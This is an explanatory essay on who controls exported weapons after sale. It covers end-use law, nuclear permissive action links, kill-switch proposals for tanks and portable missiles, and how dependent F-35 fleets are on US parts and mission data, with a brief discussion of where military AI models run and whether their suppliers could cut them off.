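# Remote disablement and refusal in weapons, and the buyer's control over their use

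## Who controls a weapon after it is sold

Remote disablement and refusal can each prevent a working weapon from doing what its owner orders. In remote disablement, someone at a distance stops the weapon, or a part it needs, by sending a signal or taking some other action. In refusal, the weapon does not carry out a valid command because of a rule or trained disposition in its software. Most weapons that states have traded allow neither, and arms trade law developed around such weapons. Data links, supplier-run software and AI models have changed what is technically possible, and governments, arms makers and AI companies now disagree about who should be able to stop a weapon once someone else owns it.

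Under the older arrangement, the buyer controls a weapon once it is delivered. When a state buys ten thousand artillery shells, the company or state that sells them is the supplier, the state that pays is the buyer, and the gun crews and their commanders are the operator. From the day the shells reach the depot, the buyer's officers decide when to fire them and at what. The shells have no receiver through which the supplier could disable them, and no licence that must be renewed. If the supplier's government dislikes the target, it can complain and refuse to sell more shells.

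### What the supplier keeps

Exporting states try to make up for this by requiring the buyer to sign an end-use agreement before the weapon ships. The agreement is a written promise about who will use the weapon and for what. The American version is worth examining because its rules are public and the United States transfers arms on a large scale. Transfers reached a record $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to State Department figures in GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit for Congress.

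Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, sets the terms for weapons supplied by the United States. The buyer must agree to keep the weapon in the hands of its own officers, employees and agents, to use it only for the purposes for which the United States supplied it, and to guard it about as well as the United States would. The buyer needs the President's consent to transfer the weapon to another country, and the President may not consent unless the United States would itself transfer the weapon to that country. For larger transfers, the President must also notify Congress, which then normally has 30 days to block the transfer, or 15 if the recipient is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies.

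A companion provision, the U.S. Code's *Purposes for which military sales or leases by the United States*, lists the purposes the arms may serve. The main ones are internal security, legitimate self-defence, hindering the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and taking part in regional or United Nations collective measures. The list is broad, and governments nearly always describe their use of force as self-defence or internal security.

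A country is penalized for a "substantial violation", judged by either the quantity of arms involved or the gravity of the consequences. It loses American credits and loan guarantees. If it breached the terms on the purpose of use, it also loses cash sales and outstanding deliveries. Either the President or Congress, by joint resolution, can find that a violation has occurred. The President can let cash sales and deliveries continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security, unless Congress has passed its own resolution, which the President can veto. The ban ends when the President decides that the violation has stopped and accepts the country's assurances that it will not recur.

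All of these penalties apply to future shipments. The United States has no legal authority to compel the return of arms it has exported (Congressional Research Service, *Modifying or Ending Sales of U.S.-Origin Defense Articles*, 2020). It has the most leverage before delivery, because the standard terms of a government-to-government sale let it cancel or suspend an order in "unusual and compelling circumstances", even after part of the order has arrived. In May 2024, while the United States was withholding some items from Israel, the National Security Advisor promised that Israel would still receive the full amount. The Congressional Research Service (2024) described a bill meant to keep up the pressure until officials certified delivery.

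The formal penalty, by contrast, has gone unused. Grimmett (2012), in *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*, a review for Congress, found that since the major revision of the law in 1976 neither the President nor Congress had ever formally determined that a violation occurred. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restrictions on Foreign Use of U.S. Weapons Systems* quotes this finding. Washington had taken milder steps, such as suspending deliveries or refusing new orders, at least once against Argentina, Israel, Indonesia and Turkey.

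One reason is political reluctance, and another is that the supplier often does not know what happened. American officials posted to embassies must carry out at least one routine check of a supplied item each quarter, usually in the course of other business. For more sensitive items, they do a yearly inventory by serial number and inspect the storage site. According to GAO, these checks have found problems such as missing night-vision devices and vehicle markings suggesting that the buyer had moved the vehicles to a unit without authorisation. The checks show where a weapon is and how well the buyer guards it, but very little about what the buyer shot at. GAO had already found in 2022 that the monitoring was not designed to detect use for a forbidden purpose. Officials learned of 12 of the potential violations on the Pentagon's list from news reports or social media.

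That list contained more than 150 incidents in February 2025. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and for the other incidents it could not produce records showing that it had decided whether the law required a report. So if a buyer fires an American shell at a forbidden target, the United States may well not raise the matter with the buyer.

Limits on re-export are more effective, and Swiss ammunition for Ukraine is the best-known recent case. Switzerland requires buyers of its arms to ask permission before passing them on. In April 2022, according to Swissinfo's *German politicians criticise Switzerland over Ukraine ammo veto*, it blocked the re-export of 12,400 Swiss-made rounds for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank that Germany was giving to Ukraine. It later turned down a Danish request to send 22 Swiss-made Piranha III infantry fighting vehicles.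 The German defence minister wrote again in October. The Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research refused on 3 November because the law of neutrality obliges Switzerland to treat both sides of a war equally, and because the country's War Materiel Act rules out supplying a state involved in an international armed conflict (*No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine*, 2022). The Swiss Federal Council confirmed the practice the following March (*Ukraine*, 2023).

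Germany had sent Ukraine 30 Gepards and had ammunition that would have worked in them. It held the rounds back because it had promised Switzerland not to re-export them, and because of whatever consequences it expected from breaking a promise to a neighbour. It probably also helped that a shipment across Europe during a public argument is far easier to detect than the firing of a single shell. The restriction was partly a matter of policy, since the Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2022) had refused transfers of finished weapons in June while still allowing Swiss parts to go to European arms makers.

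### Four places a "no" can come from

A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives into it. A buyer who chooses these instead of shells might get a few hundred of them, with control tablets, an image-recognition model that picks out vehicles, and a yearly software contract. The operator can then abort a particular strike if a bus pulls up. The supplier's government can order the manufacturer to stop serving the buyer, and the manufacturer can decide to stop on its own if the munition depends on a server it runs. The munition's software can also block the dive if it classifies the target as an ambulance.

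Four terms describe what is going on in such cases, and people often run them together.

A use restriction is a limit set by contract or law, such as a clause that allows the buyer to fly an attack drone only over its own territory. By itself, the restriction does not physically prevent the buyer from flying the drone across the border, just as it would not prevent the buyer from firing a shell across it.

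Denial of support means withholding what a weapon needs to stay useful, such as batteries, spare parts, repairs and new data. If the supplier stops updating the recognition model, the munitions in the depot will still fly the next day, but a year later they will miss vehicles that the enemy has since repainted or bought. Denial of support is the main worry of countries that fly the American F-35 fighter.

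Remote disablement takes effect immediately. Someone sends a command that locks the munition or calls off its attack, or shuts down a service it needs to launch. The term describes the method regardless of who uses it, so it covers both an operator's abort button and a manufacturer's lock-out, though the two are very different politically.

A refusal occurs when a working munition does not carry out a valid order from its operator, even though nobody has sent a signal to disable it. A munition that falls from the sky because the enemy has jammed its link has not refused, although the soldier operating it may find it hard to tell the difference.

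The categories can overlap. If the manufacturer writes the buyer's border into a drone's navigation software, a restriction on use becomes a refusal by the machine. The machine may not count as a separate source of control in this case, because somebody chose the border and the drone that turns back is carrying out that person's decision months later. This seems right for a fixed rule, where the useful question is whether the manufacturer, its government or the buyer wrote it. A trained model is a harder case, because its behaviour comes from its training data and it may refuse an order that no one anticipated.

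### AI components, in the cloud and at the edge

An AI component is a part of a weapon system whose behaviour comes from training on examples, whereas an ordinary program follows written instructions. Its core is a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In the loitering munition, the model takes in a camera image and outputs a classification such as "truck, 90 per cent". Other models are used far from any warhead, to sort intelligence reports or propose targets to a headquarters. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model, even if its maker objects.

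A supplier's control over a model after sale depends partly on where the model runs. In a cloud deployment, the model runs in a data centre, and the weapon or the headquarters reaches it over a link. Whoever operates the data centre can cut off the model, and so can anyone who breaks the link. In an edge deployment, the model runs on a computer inside the weapon, and the supplier has no similar control unless the design includes a lock or the model needs regular updates to stay useful.

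OpenAI relied on this distinction in early 2026, when it made an agreement with the Pentagon just after the department had moved against OpenAI's competitor Anthropic for refusing unrestricted use of its models. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains OpenAI's reasoning that a weapon making its own decisions on a battlefield must carry its model on board, because an enemy can easily sever a connection. Keeping OpenAI's models in the cloud should therefore keep them out of fully autonomous weapons.

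Anthropic did not accept the premise, and its objection is a good one. Drones in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on a very cheap computer to judge in a split second whether something is a target, and leave the rest to the cloud. A large model in a data centre can do most of the work that leads up to a strike without being on the drone. *Defining Autonomy*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same arrangement as two layers, one on the platform and the other the "orchestration" software above it, which merges sensor feeds, assigns tasks and tracks every drone. Ukraine's version, Delta, connects around 400 types of drone. A supplier who could switch off that upper layer would not need to disable individual munitions.

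### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon. Most American arguments rely on the one in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which the department revised in January 2023. It covers any system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it, or if it has an off switch, which the directive also addresses.

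The test for autonomy depends on the human's role, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) stresses, and hardly at all on technical sophistication. A crude munition that homes in on any radar it detects could count as autonomous, while a very capable model that gives an officer a target list to approve would not. The directive permits autonomous weapons, provided that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

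Autonomy and refusal are also separate properties. A drone that a pilot steers throughout its flight can refuse to cross a programmed border, while an autonomous munition may have no capacity to refuse and attack whatever matches its target profile.

The definition of an autonomous weapon may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. CSIS wants the new text to cover orchestration software as well as the munition, arguing that the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing categories, which people already confuse with one another.

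The same memorandum shows how much the American government now worries about a supplier's refusal when it is the buyer. Its agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. In effect, the White House wants the same control over its AI that the state in the first example has over its shells. As a supplier, the United States has the opposite problem. Its inspectors count missiles in storerooms but cannot see what the buyer does with them. If the maker could lock a weapon remotely, the end-use agreement could be enforced in a way it never has been. Does software change who decides on the use of a weapon, or does it mostly speed up pressure that suppliers could always apply? Where it does shift the decision, should it?

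## Weapons that work only with a code

The United States has fitted locks of this kind to nuclear weapons since the 1960s. By then it had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use alongside its own forces, and some hung under the host countries' own aircraft. An American custodian was supposed to keep each weapon until Washington released it. But an American team inspecting bases in Germany and Turkey found aircraft ready for take-off with live nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible American control was a teenage sentry with a carbine. At the German airfield the team asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a nuclear weapons scientist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

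President Kennedy wondered whether this arrangement was legal, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington library of declassified documents. He stopped sending more weapons to the allies until his officials had plans for a lock, later called a permissive action link.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in the NATO commands, including those meant for American forces. A memo by Jerome Wiesner, the President's science adviser, is attached to the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), and lists four possible purposes for a lock. It could stop a single deranged person, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, or keep American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or in battle. The fourth purpose, and the hardest to achieve, was to make a weapon useless to a group or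 foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the hardware then available would probably stop a deranged individual from using a weapon and would deter troops from acting without orders. It was not enough to protect a seized weapon, because a captor with time could bypass the lock unless the weapon destroyed itself in response. The simplest early design would have delayed a skilled intruder for two to four hours.

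The locks cost little compared with the rest of the arsenal. Wiesner priced five programmes, from $2.9 million to cover the missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on alert, to $23.4 million to cover everything. Kennedy chose the full programme. By March 1963 the work had the highest national priority, under the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

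Wiesner also left open who would hold the code. Any level of command could keep it, and if circumstances demanded, the President could release it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would make the weapon exactly as ready as before. The lock therefore let the people at the top choose how far down to pass the decision to use the weapon, and change their minds later.

### How the lock works

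*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, defines a permissive action link as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. The engineering is secret, but the published descriptions are consistent on the general design.

The unlock code comes from a headquarters, away from the crew. If the President orders an attack, the order travels down the chain of command with its own authentication, so the crew can tell it is genuine. The order authorizes the crew to use the weapon, but they also need the unlock code to make it work. To enter the code on early missile locks, someone had to plug a portable box into the weapon. Later designs let an aircraft's crew enter it from the cockpit.

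The code goes to a receiver inside the weapon, placed where nobody can reach it without taking the weapon apart. In a 1961 prototype, the receiver completed the arming circuits only when it got the right signal. A crew without the code could load and drop the bomb but could not arm it.

The early codes had only four digits, so a thief making one try every ten seconds could run through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Later locks have longer codes and allow only a few attempts. If those fail, the weapon disables itself and has to go back to the plant for reassembly.

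Some American weapons also have a command disablement system. The lock is normally engaged until someone enters the right code, whereas a person has to trigger disablement, for instance because attackers are about to overrun the site. The system then breaks essential components without an explosion, leaving the warhead inoperable. A further device, the active protection system, damages critical parts automatically when it senses a break-in. The department installs each of these two systems on only some weapons.

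A permissive action link also differs from the sort of lock-out that a drone manufacturer might use. The lock-out stops a weapon that would otherwise fire, so it fails if the signal does not arrive, for example because an enemy has jammed communications. A weapon with a permissive action link stays disabled unless the unlock code arrives, so jamming the code would prevent the owner from using it.

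### Always and never

People who work on nuclear weapons have an "always/never" rule, which says that a weapon must always work when the President orders its use and never detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense limits the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. These limits apply before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate a similar probability for deliberate misuse by a mutinous officer.

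The two halves of the rule conflict, because every barrier against unwanted use is another part that can fail when a real order comes. This happened with the American W47, a submarine missile warhead with a safety wire in its core that the arming mechanism was meant to pull out. After long storage, the wire tended to break as it was pulled, and for a time much of the American missile submarine fleet carried defective warheads.

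The American military resisted permissive action links for years, and some officials asked in 1962 whether a crash programme would make weapons less reliable. Wiesner answered that the devices were too simple to do that. He thought the real danger was that the code might not reach the unit in time, which he called a problem of communication and management. Commanders were eventually persuaded because the locks gave them more freedom. In a crisis they could scatter weapons to keep an enemy from destroying them all at once, without losing control over their use. Even so, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks in 1981.

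Crews of Minuteman, the American missile based in underground silos, used an eight-digit panel to enable their missiles. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, maintains that they kept it set to 00000000 until 1977. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force denied this to Congress. Blair has the better evidence. He quotes the 1973 technical manual, which gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and cites a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. He also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It records that in 1977 the command set out to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so that one of the two crew members could safely sleep on duty. This suggests that crews had access to the code until then, in which case they could have enabled the missiles whatever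 its digits were.

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused permissive action links, which lock the warhead, with "use control systems", which control its launch. The correction is fair, but neither protects against a crew that already has the code. Today the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the Minuteman codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

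Britain has done without such codes on its own weapons. Jones's BBC investigation, *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, found that the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a bicycle-lock key until the early years of the Blair government, and that the military had resisted Whitehall proposals to fit permissive action links. *British nuclear security* (Braverman, 2007) reproduces a passage describing a panel that a person could open with a coin, with no code to enter and no second key. The Royal Navy held that it could trust its officers. The defence ministry defended its safeguards when the story broke, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007).

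Britain has retired its nuclear bombs, and submarines now carry all of its nuclear weapons. These weapons have no permissive action links either. Gower, a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the defence ministry, gives a reason in *United Kingdom* (2019). Each prime minister writes a sealed letter to the submarine commanders, to be opened only if an attack seems to have destroyed the government. If the letter tells a commander to retaliate, the submarine must already have everything it needs to launch, because there may be nobody left in London to send a code.

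Britain relies on procedure instead of coded locks. Two people handle a firing order at every stage from the Prime Minister onwards. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode it with separate sets of cryptographic material. This would not stop a crew that acted together. But the weapons never leave British custody, whereas the United States first introduced its locks for weapons that foreign pilots could use. It therefore seems reasonable for Britain to give more weight than the United States did in Germany to ensuring that its weapons always work when ordered to fire.

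### Why tanks have no such lock

The United States had advantages with the NATO locks that an arms exporter lacks. It still owned the weapons and had custodians next to them, and Wiesner pointed out that a headquarters able to send an order to fire could send the code the same way. A state that buys tanks owns them, may have hundreds, and expects their crews to open fire without asking anyone's permission.

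The idea came up again in 2014, after the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. ISIS used these weapons to take the Mosul Dam from outgunned Kurdish forces. The United States then bombed equipment it had supplied and sent the Kurds more arms. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, argued in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (2014) that exporters should consider building in a way to turn such weapons off. His model was the remote lock on a stolen iPhone.

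In his simplest design, a timer would disable a tank or missile with onboard electronics after a set date unless the weapon received a coded "renew" signal from a satellite. The signal would be sent routinely and withheld only if the weapon had been stolen. This is closer to a permissive action link than to a phone lock, because a thief would gain nothing by blocking the signal.

The renewal interval is hard to set. ISIS took the dam about eight weeks after Mosul, so a monthly renewal would have been quick enough to matter there. But every Iraqi tank would also have needed a fresh signal each month during the war, and a month of successful jamming could have immobilised the army. A yearly renewal would have been much safer for the Iraqis but would have left ISIS with working tanks for the whole campaign. Zittrain told Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* that some equipment,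 such as remotely piloted drones, already depends on a link to a distant base. A tank does not, so giving it one adds a weakness.

In his Scientific American essay, Zittrain acknowledged that the switch might fail when needed or, worse, that an enemy might hack it and use it against the owner. Tanks start without a key for a related reason, since keys get lost on a battlefield. He also worried that exporters who trusted their switches would sell more weapons, leaving the world worse off if the switches proved easy to defeat.

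He considered three possible holders of the switch. If the buyer's government held it, the switch would be an anti-theft device, and few buyers would object in principle. If the supplier's government held it, the switch would, in his words, turn weaponry "into a service rather than a product". He accepted that many buyers would then go elsewhere, though some might find that only the United States would sell to them. He also imagined giving the switch to the United Nations Security Council. A veto would usually block its use there, but an embargo on a group like ISIS could take effect without military action. Most of the political argument depends on who holds the switch, though the engineering could be nearly the same in all three cases.

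### Missiles that one person can carry

Among conventional weapons, the case for requiring a code is strongest for portable anti-aircraft missiles. A single person can carry one and fire it at an airliner. In the 1980s the United States gave several hundred Stinger missiles to Afghan resistance groups. It later offered $100,000 or more apiece to get them back but recovered only a few dozen, according to the Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015), a Geneva study of how such missiles might be locked. The alternative is to protect the airliners, but the US Department of Homeland Security estimated that anti-missile equipment for American airliners alone would cost $43 billion over 20 years.

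Governments have supported the idea in principle since 2003. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their arms export controls, calls on members to build launch controls into newly designed portable missiles as the technology becomes available, provided they do not make the weapon less effective for its legal user. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted the same wording, and the G8 agreed to examine whether such controls were feasible. Schroeder, writing for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, urged producer states to study their feasibility. In 2012 Anthony Cordesman of CSIS proposed a small chip that would disable the missile outside a permitted area, or after a given date unless someone entered a code to extend its life.

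Restricting where the missile can be fired is difficult because its battery may run out before a satellite navigation receiver finds its position. A Stinger's battery lasts 45 seconds once activated, and soldiers train to activate, aim and fire within ten. A receiver that has been sitting in a crate can need 15 minutes. Keeping the receiver on standby would fix this, but it would require a second power source that somebody has to charge and inspect, and the weapon is designed to be stored for years with almost no maintenance.

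A time limit is easier because the receiver can get the time from the satellites almost at once and compare it with a stored expiry date. A manufacturer could also make batteries that fail after a few years, although armed groups have already improvised replacement batteries for older missiles.

The Small Arms Survey study considers keys, keypads and wireless tokens as ways to make a missile work only with a code. A thief might well steal the token along with the missile. A more promising place for the code is the device that shows the soldier whether an aircraft is friendly. Units already reload its secret codes at headquarters every few days, and they could load permission to fire at the same time. The missile can currently fire without the device, so manufacturers would have to redesign the launcher to require it.

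Any of these schemes would need depots, code management and trained staff, and according to the study the cost would probably be significant. It is harder to decide who should hold the equipment that renews permission. If the supplier keeps it at home, the buyer has to ask a foreign government for renewal every time the permission for its air defences is due to expire, possibly during a war that government disapproves of. If the buyer holds it, looters who empty the missile depot may find the equipment too. None of these schemes would affect the thousands of older missiles already in circulation, the kind that looters took in Libya and Syria.

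The same study mentions an approach that needs no code. Newer missiles form an image of the target, and software might learn to recognise an airliner and prevent the launch. The weapon would then refuse to fire whether a thief or its rightful owner was using it.

As of early 2015, the study found no portable missile that appeared to have a secure control of any of these kinds, and most producing countries had not released a new model since the 2003 agreement. The following year, the CIA sought a way to give Syrian rebels anti-aircraft weapons that it could still restrict by place or time. Fortune (2016) reported that no such missile existed, at least publicly, and that the short-lived battery was again an obstacle. Exporters may have had little reason to press their other customers to accept such controls, because buyers of advanced weapons already depended on them for parts and software.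 That dependence gave suppliers some of the same power without requiring buyers to accept a lock in the contract.

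## Withholding parts, software and data from exported weapons

The F-35, an American stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin, is the best-known example of this dependence. The programme has 19 foreign partners and customers, many of them in Europe. In March 2025, after President Trump suspended military aid to Ukraine, newspapers in several European countries asked whether Washington could also switch off an ally's F-35s remotely. Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at Hensoldt, a German defence company that works with Lockheed Martin, said such a "kill switch" was more than a rumour.

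Within days, officials denied that the F-35 could be disabled remotely. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said on 5 March that he had no indication this was possible, and that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said the jets could not be blocked by outside interference with their electronics. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article on the defence news site TWZ about what foreign users depend on, reports that Lockheed Martin referred journalists to both statements. On 18 March the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the programme for the Pentagon, told reporters "There is no kill switch", according to Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'*.

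Few of the people who deny that the F-35 has a kill switch could have checked. The Dutch defence ministry admitted in written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Nordkamp (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2025), that it does not have the source code of all its American weapons. Gijs Tuinman, then state secretary for defence, wrote that the ministry knew of no kill switch and, when asked for his grounds, cited the programme office's assurance. Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage* calls the kill-switch story a false narrative and cites officials from seven European countries, but the Norwegian and Finnish remarks only praise the aircraft.

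Even so, the denials are probably true. TWZ found no evidence of a kill switch in any F-35 in service, and the United States has little reason to install one. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, argued that American arms exports would end if a manufacturer disabled its customers' jets (reported in Ukrinform's *Pistorius rules out possibility of US 'kill switch' for F-35 jets*). The United States can also ruin an ally's F-35 fleet without a switch, by ending its support for the jets.

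### What the jet needs from the United States

The simplest way a buyer depends on the seller is for spare parts. Lockheed Martin counts 1,450 F-35 suppliers in the United States and 80 in 11 other countries, according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch*. The company also keeps the rights to key technical data, which lets it limit the repairs a customer may do at home. Many boxes of critical electronics come sealed for export-control reasons, so the customer's air force cannot open one that fails and must send it to an approved facility. According to TWZ, replacements would be extremely difficult to find on the grey market because even small components need such precise manufacture. American squadrons also run short of parts, and in 2020 GAO listed parts shortages and limited repair capacity among the problems of keeping their F-35s going.

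Squadrons order these parts through a logistics network. The original version, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), also tracks the condition of every part and helps to plan missions. Defense News (2016) reported that each squadron's server sends data to a national server, which passes it to a single global hub that handles orders for parts. The Pentagon has been replacing ALIS with a network called ODIN, but had not finished by February 2026.

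The same network delivers mission data files to the jet. A mission data file is the library of threats and signals that the aircraft's software needs to recognise what its sensors detect. When an F-35 picks up a radar transmission, the software compares it with the models in the file, and the pilot can see from a match what kind of missile battery is transmitting. Planners use the same data to plot a route on which enemy radars are least likely to see the jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* describes the files as the brains of such an aircraft and says they help it tell friend from foe.

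A file goes out of date when an enemy changes how its radars behave. TWZ's *Electronic Warfare Systems On Ukraine’s F-16s Getting Specially Tuned To Russian Threats* includes an example from Craig Andrle, a retired US Air Force colonel whose F-35s had flown patrols near Russia. Intelligence officers and pilots knew where a Russian SA-20 air defence battery was, but the jet did not identify it, possibly because the Russians were running the radar in a mode they reserve for wartime. The aircraft flagged the signal, specialists updated the data and loaded it back into the jet, and NATO aircraft could then recognise the battery.

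For most foreign users, the specialists who do this work are in Florida. The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing lists eleven countries, including Britain, Japan and Poland, that pay the full cost of a unit that helps them program and test their mission data. American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. The 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron at Eglin Air Force Base took over the work on 11 May 2026, according to *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026), from the US military news service DVIDS. Some of the foreign teams do much of the programming themselves. According to Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, Italy's team finished its first file on its own, but it did so within the American-run complex. If the United States cut off access, the Italians would lose the use of the laboratory, though they would keep their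 experience.

Britain asked early on for its own reprogramming laboratory and renewed the request in 2006, but the United States gave its final refusal in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, whom TWZ quotes. Sweetman says American officials judged that their partners were already committed and would trust the United States to act in good faith. Lockheed Martin maintains that the British fleet operates independently, and cites Britain's ability to fit non-American weapons to its jets as an example. This ability gives Britain real freedom in choosing weapons, but it does not help the jets recognise new radars.

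### What a cut-off would do over time

In the first days of a cutoff, the jets would lose almost nothing, because the parts in storage and the data already on the aircraft would still be usable. RUSI, a London defence think tank, accepts that nobody can stop an F-35 from flying on a given day. Other losses could come sooner. TWZ suggests that Washington might also block the ally's access to American satellite communications. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, argued that a country that gets all its targeting, long-range communications, surveillance and munitions from the United States has a bigger problem than its F-35 data.

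The next limit comes after about a month. It is documented, but the evidence is ten years old and concerns ALIS. In 2016 a squadron's server could store data for about 30 days without reaching the national server. The Pentagon said the whole fleet could operate offline for up to 30 days while maintainers tracked the work themselves. GAO and the programme office disagreed about what a longer failure would do. GAO warned that the central servers had no backup and that losing one "could take the entire F-35 fleet offline". Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, then head of the programme, said there was "absolutely" no truth in the claim that a lost connection could ground the fleet. His office thought squadrons would at worst have to manage maintenance by hand, as they do with older jets.

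Bogdan was probably right that the jets could still take off, but both sides were discussing an accident, in which everyone would be trying to restore the connection. General Ellen Pawlikowski, who ran the Air Force's logistics command, said that she could refuel an F-35 without ALIS and replace a part if she had a spare. She would eventually have to report the repair to the supply chain. In a deliberate cut-off, the squadron would not receive another spare even if it reported every repair.

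After several months, the number of jets that could fly would depend on the stock of parts. VBS's *F-35A* (2023), a fact sheet from the Swiss defence ministry, states that Switzerland will be able to guard its airspace and train pilots for at least six months with the borders closed and no parts going in or out. This is a planning figure for aircraft that Switzerland had ordered but not yet received. An air force flying combat missions every day would use up its parts faster. It could then strip some jets for parts to keep others flying, but this would shrink its fleet.

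The only evidence on the effects of a year-long cut-off is analysts' judgement. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that foreign F-35s without parts, maintenance support and American networks would "quickly be hobbled". Without software updates, she said, they could fly but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down. TWZ agrees, but neither estimates when this would happen. The timing would depend a good deal on the opponent. A year-old data file might work well against a country that had not changed its radars, but the SA-20 episode suggests that Russia could make part of a file useless by changing a setting.

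The closest precedent is Turkey, which the United States expelled from the F-35 programme in 2019, mainly for buying Russian S-400 air defence missiles. The United States withheld jets and parts that Turkey had already paid for, and the programme dropped the Turkish companies that made components. The case shows that the United States is willing to cut off a NATO ally. But the jets never reached the Turkish air force, so the case is no guide to how long a fleet already in service could keep flying after being cut off.

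### Stocks, exemptions and a "jailbreak"

Finland, which is buying 64 F-35s and has a long border with Russia, has prepared for a cut-off more thoroughly than most. Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Air Force commander confirms F-35 programme on track* reports that it required a fighter that could operate independently for a set period. Its negotiators secured a crisis stock of spare parts, which most other users lack, according to Olli Pekka Suorsa, a defence researcher cited in Realtid's *Myten om F-35:s ”kill switch*. Stratagem's *Finlands’s F-35 sustainment approach* adds that Finland keeps a large stock of weapons in the country. Finnish factories make front sections for the F-35 and can assemble its engines, so the programme would lose a supplier if Finland were cut off. Finland still depends on the United States for software, encryption, satellite navigation and communications.

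The Netherlands may be more typical. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 how long Dutch stocks would last without American deliveries, the ministry did not say. It said it had based the stocks on years of experience with its suppliers, so they were presumably planned on the assumption that deliveries would continue. In the same answers, the ministry claimed full operational sovereignty over its American weapons but acknowledged that a block on spare parts would affect their use.

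Israel has the widest exemption. TWZ describes it as the only user with a deal to run its jets outside the logistics network, install its own software and do the heaviest maintenance itself. But it still needs spare parts from abroad, and the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing lists it among the countries that pay for mission data support, so it may be less independent than it appears.

In February 2026 Tuinman suggested on a Dutch radio station's podcast that users without an exemption might get around the software restrictions on their own. He said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", though he admitted he should never say so. Jailbreaking a phone means breaking the maker's locks so that it accepts software from other sources. Tuinman gave no details, and Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, thought he might have been speaking figuratively.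 The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) pointed out that no outsider could verify the claim.

Tuinman's earlier answers to parliament make his jailbreak remark less believable. Eleven months before the podcast, he had written that the ministry often lacked the technical knowledge to maintain such software, even if it could get a licence for the source code. After the podcast, a member of parliament asked whether a jailbreak was technically possible and whether the contracts allowed it. Tuinman's successor addressed neither question in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD) aan de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), and replied that the remark had concerned a very unlikely and undesirable situation.

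Even after a successful jailbreak, the Dutch would have to write their own mission data and would still need spare parts, such as those for the engine. Trevithick thinks a jailbreak could itself prompt the United States to stop sending parts, if it had not already done so. Tuinman made a better argument on the same podcast, that an F-35 without further updates would still be superior to other fighters. That may well be true for patrolling Dutch airspace, but it is more doubtful for flying into Russian air defences, where the F-35's advantages matter most.

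### Finer control over Ukraine's weapons

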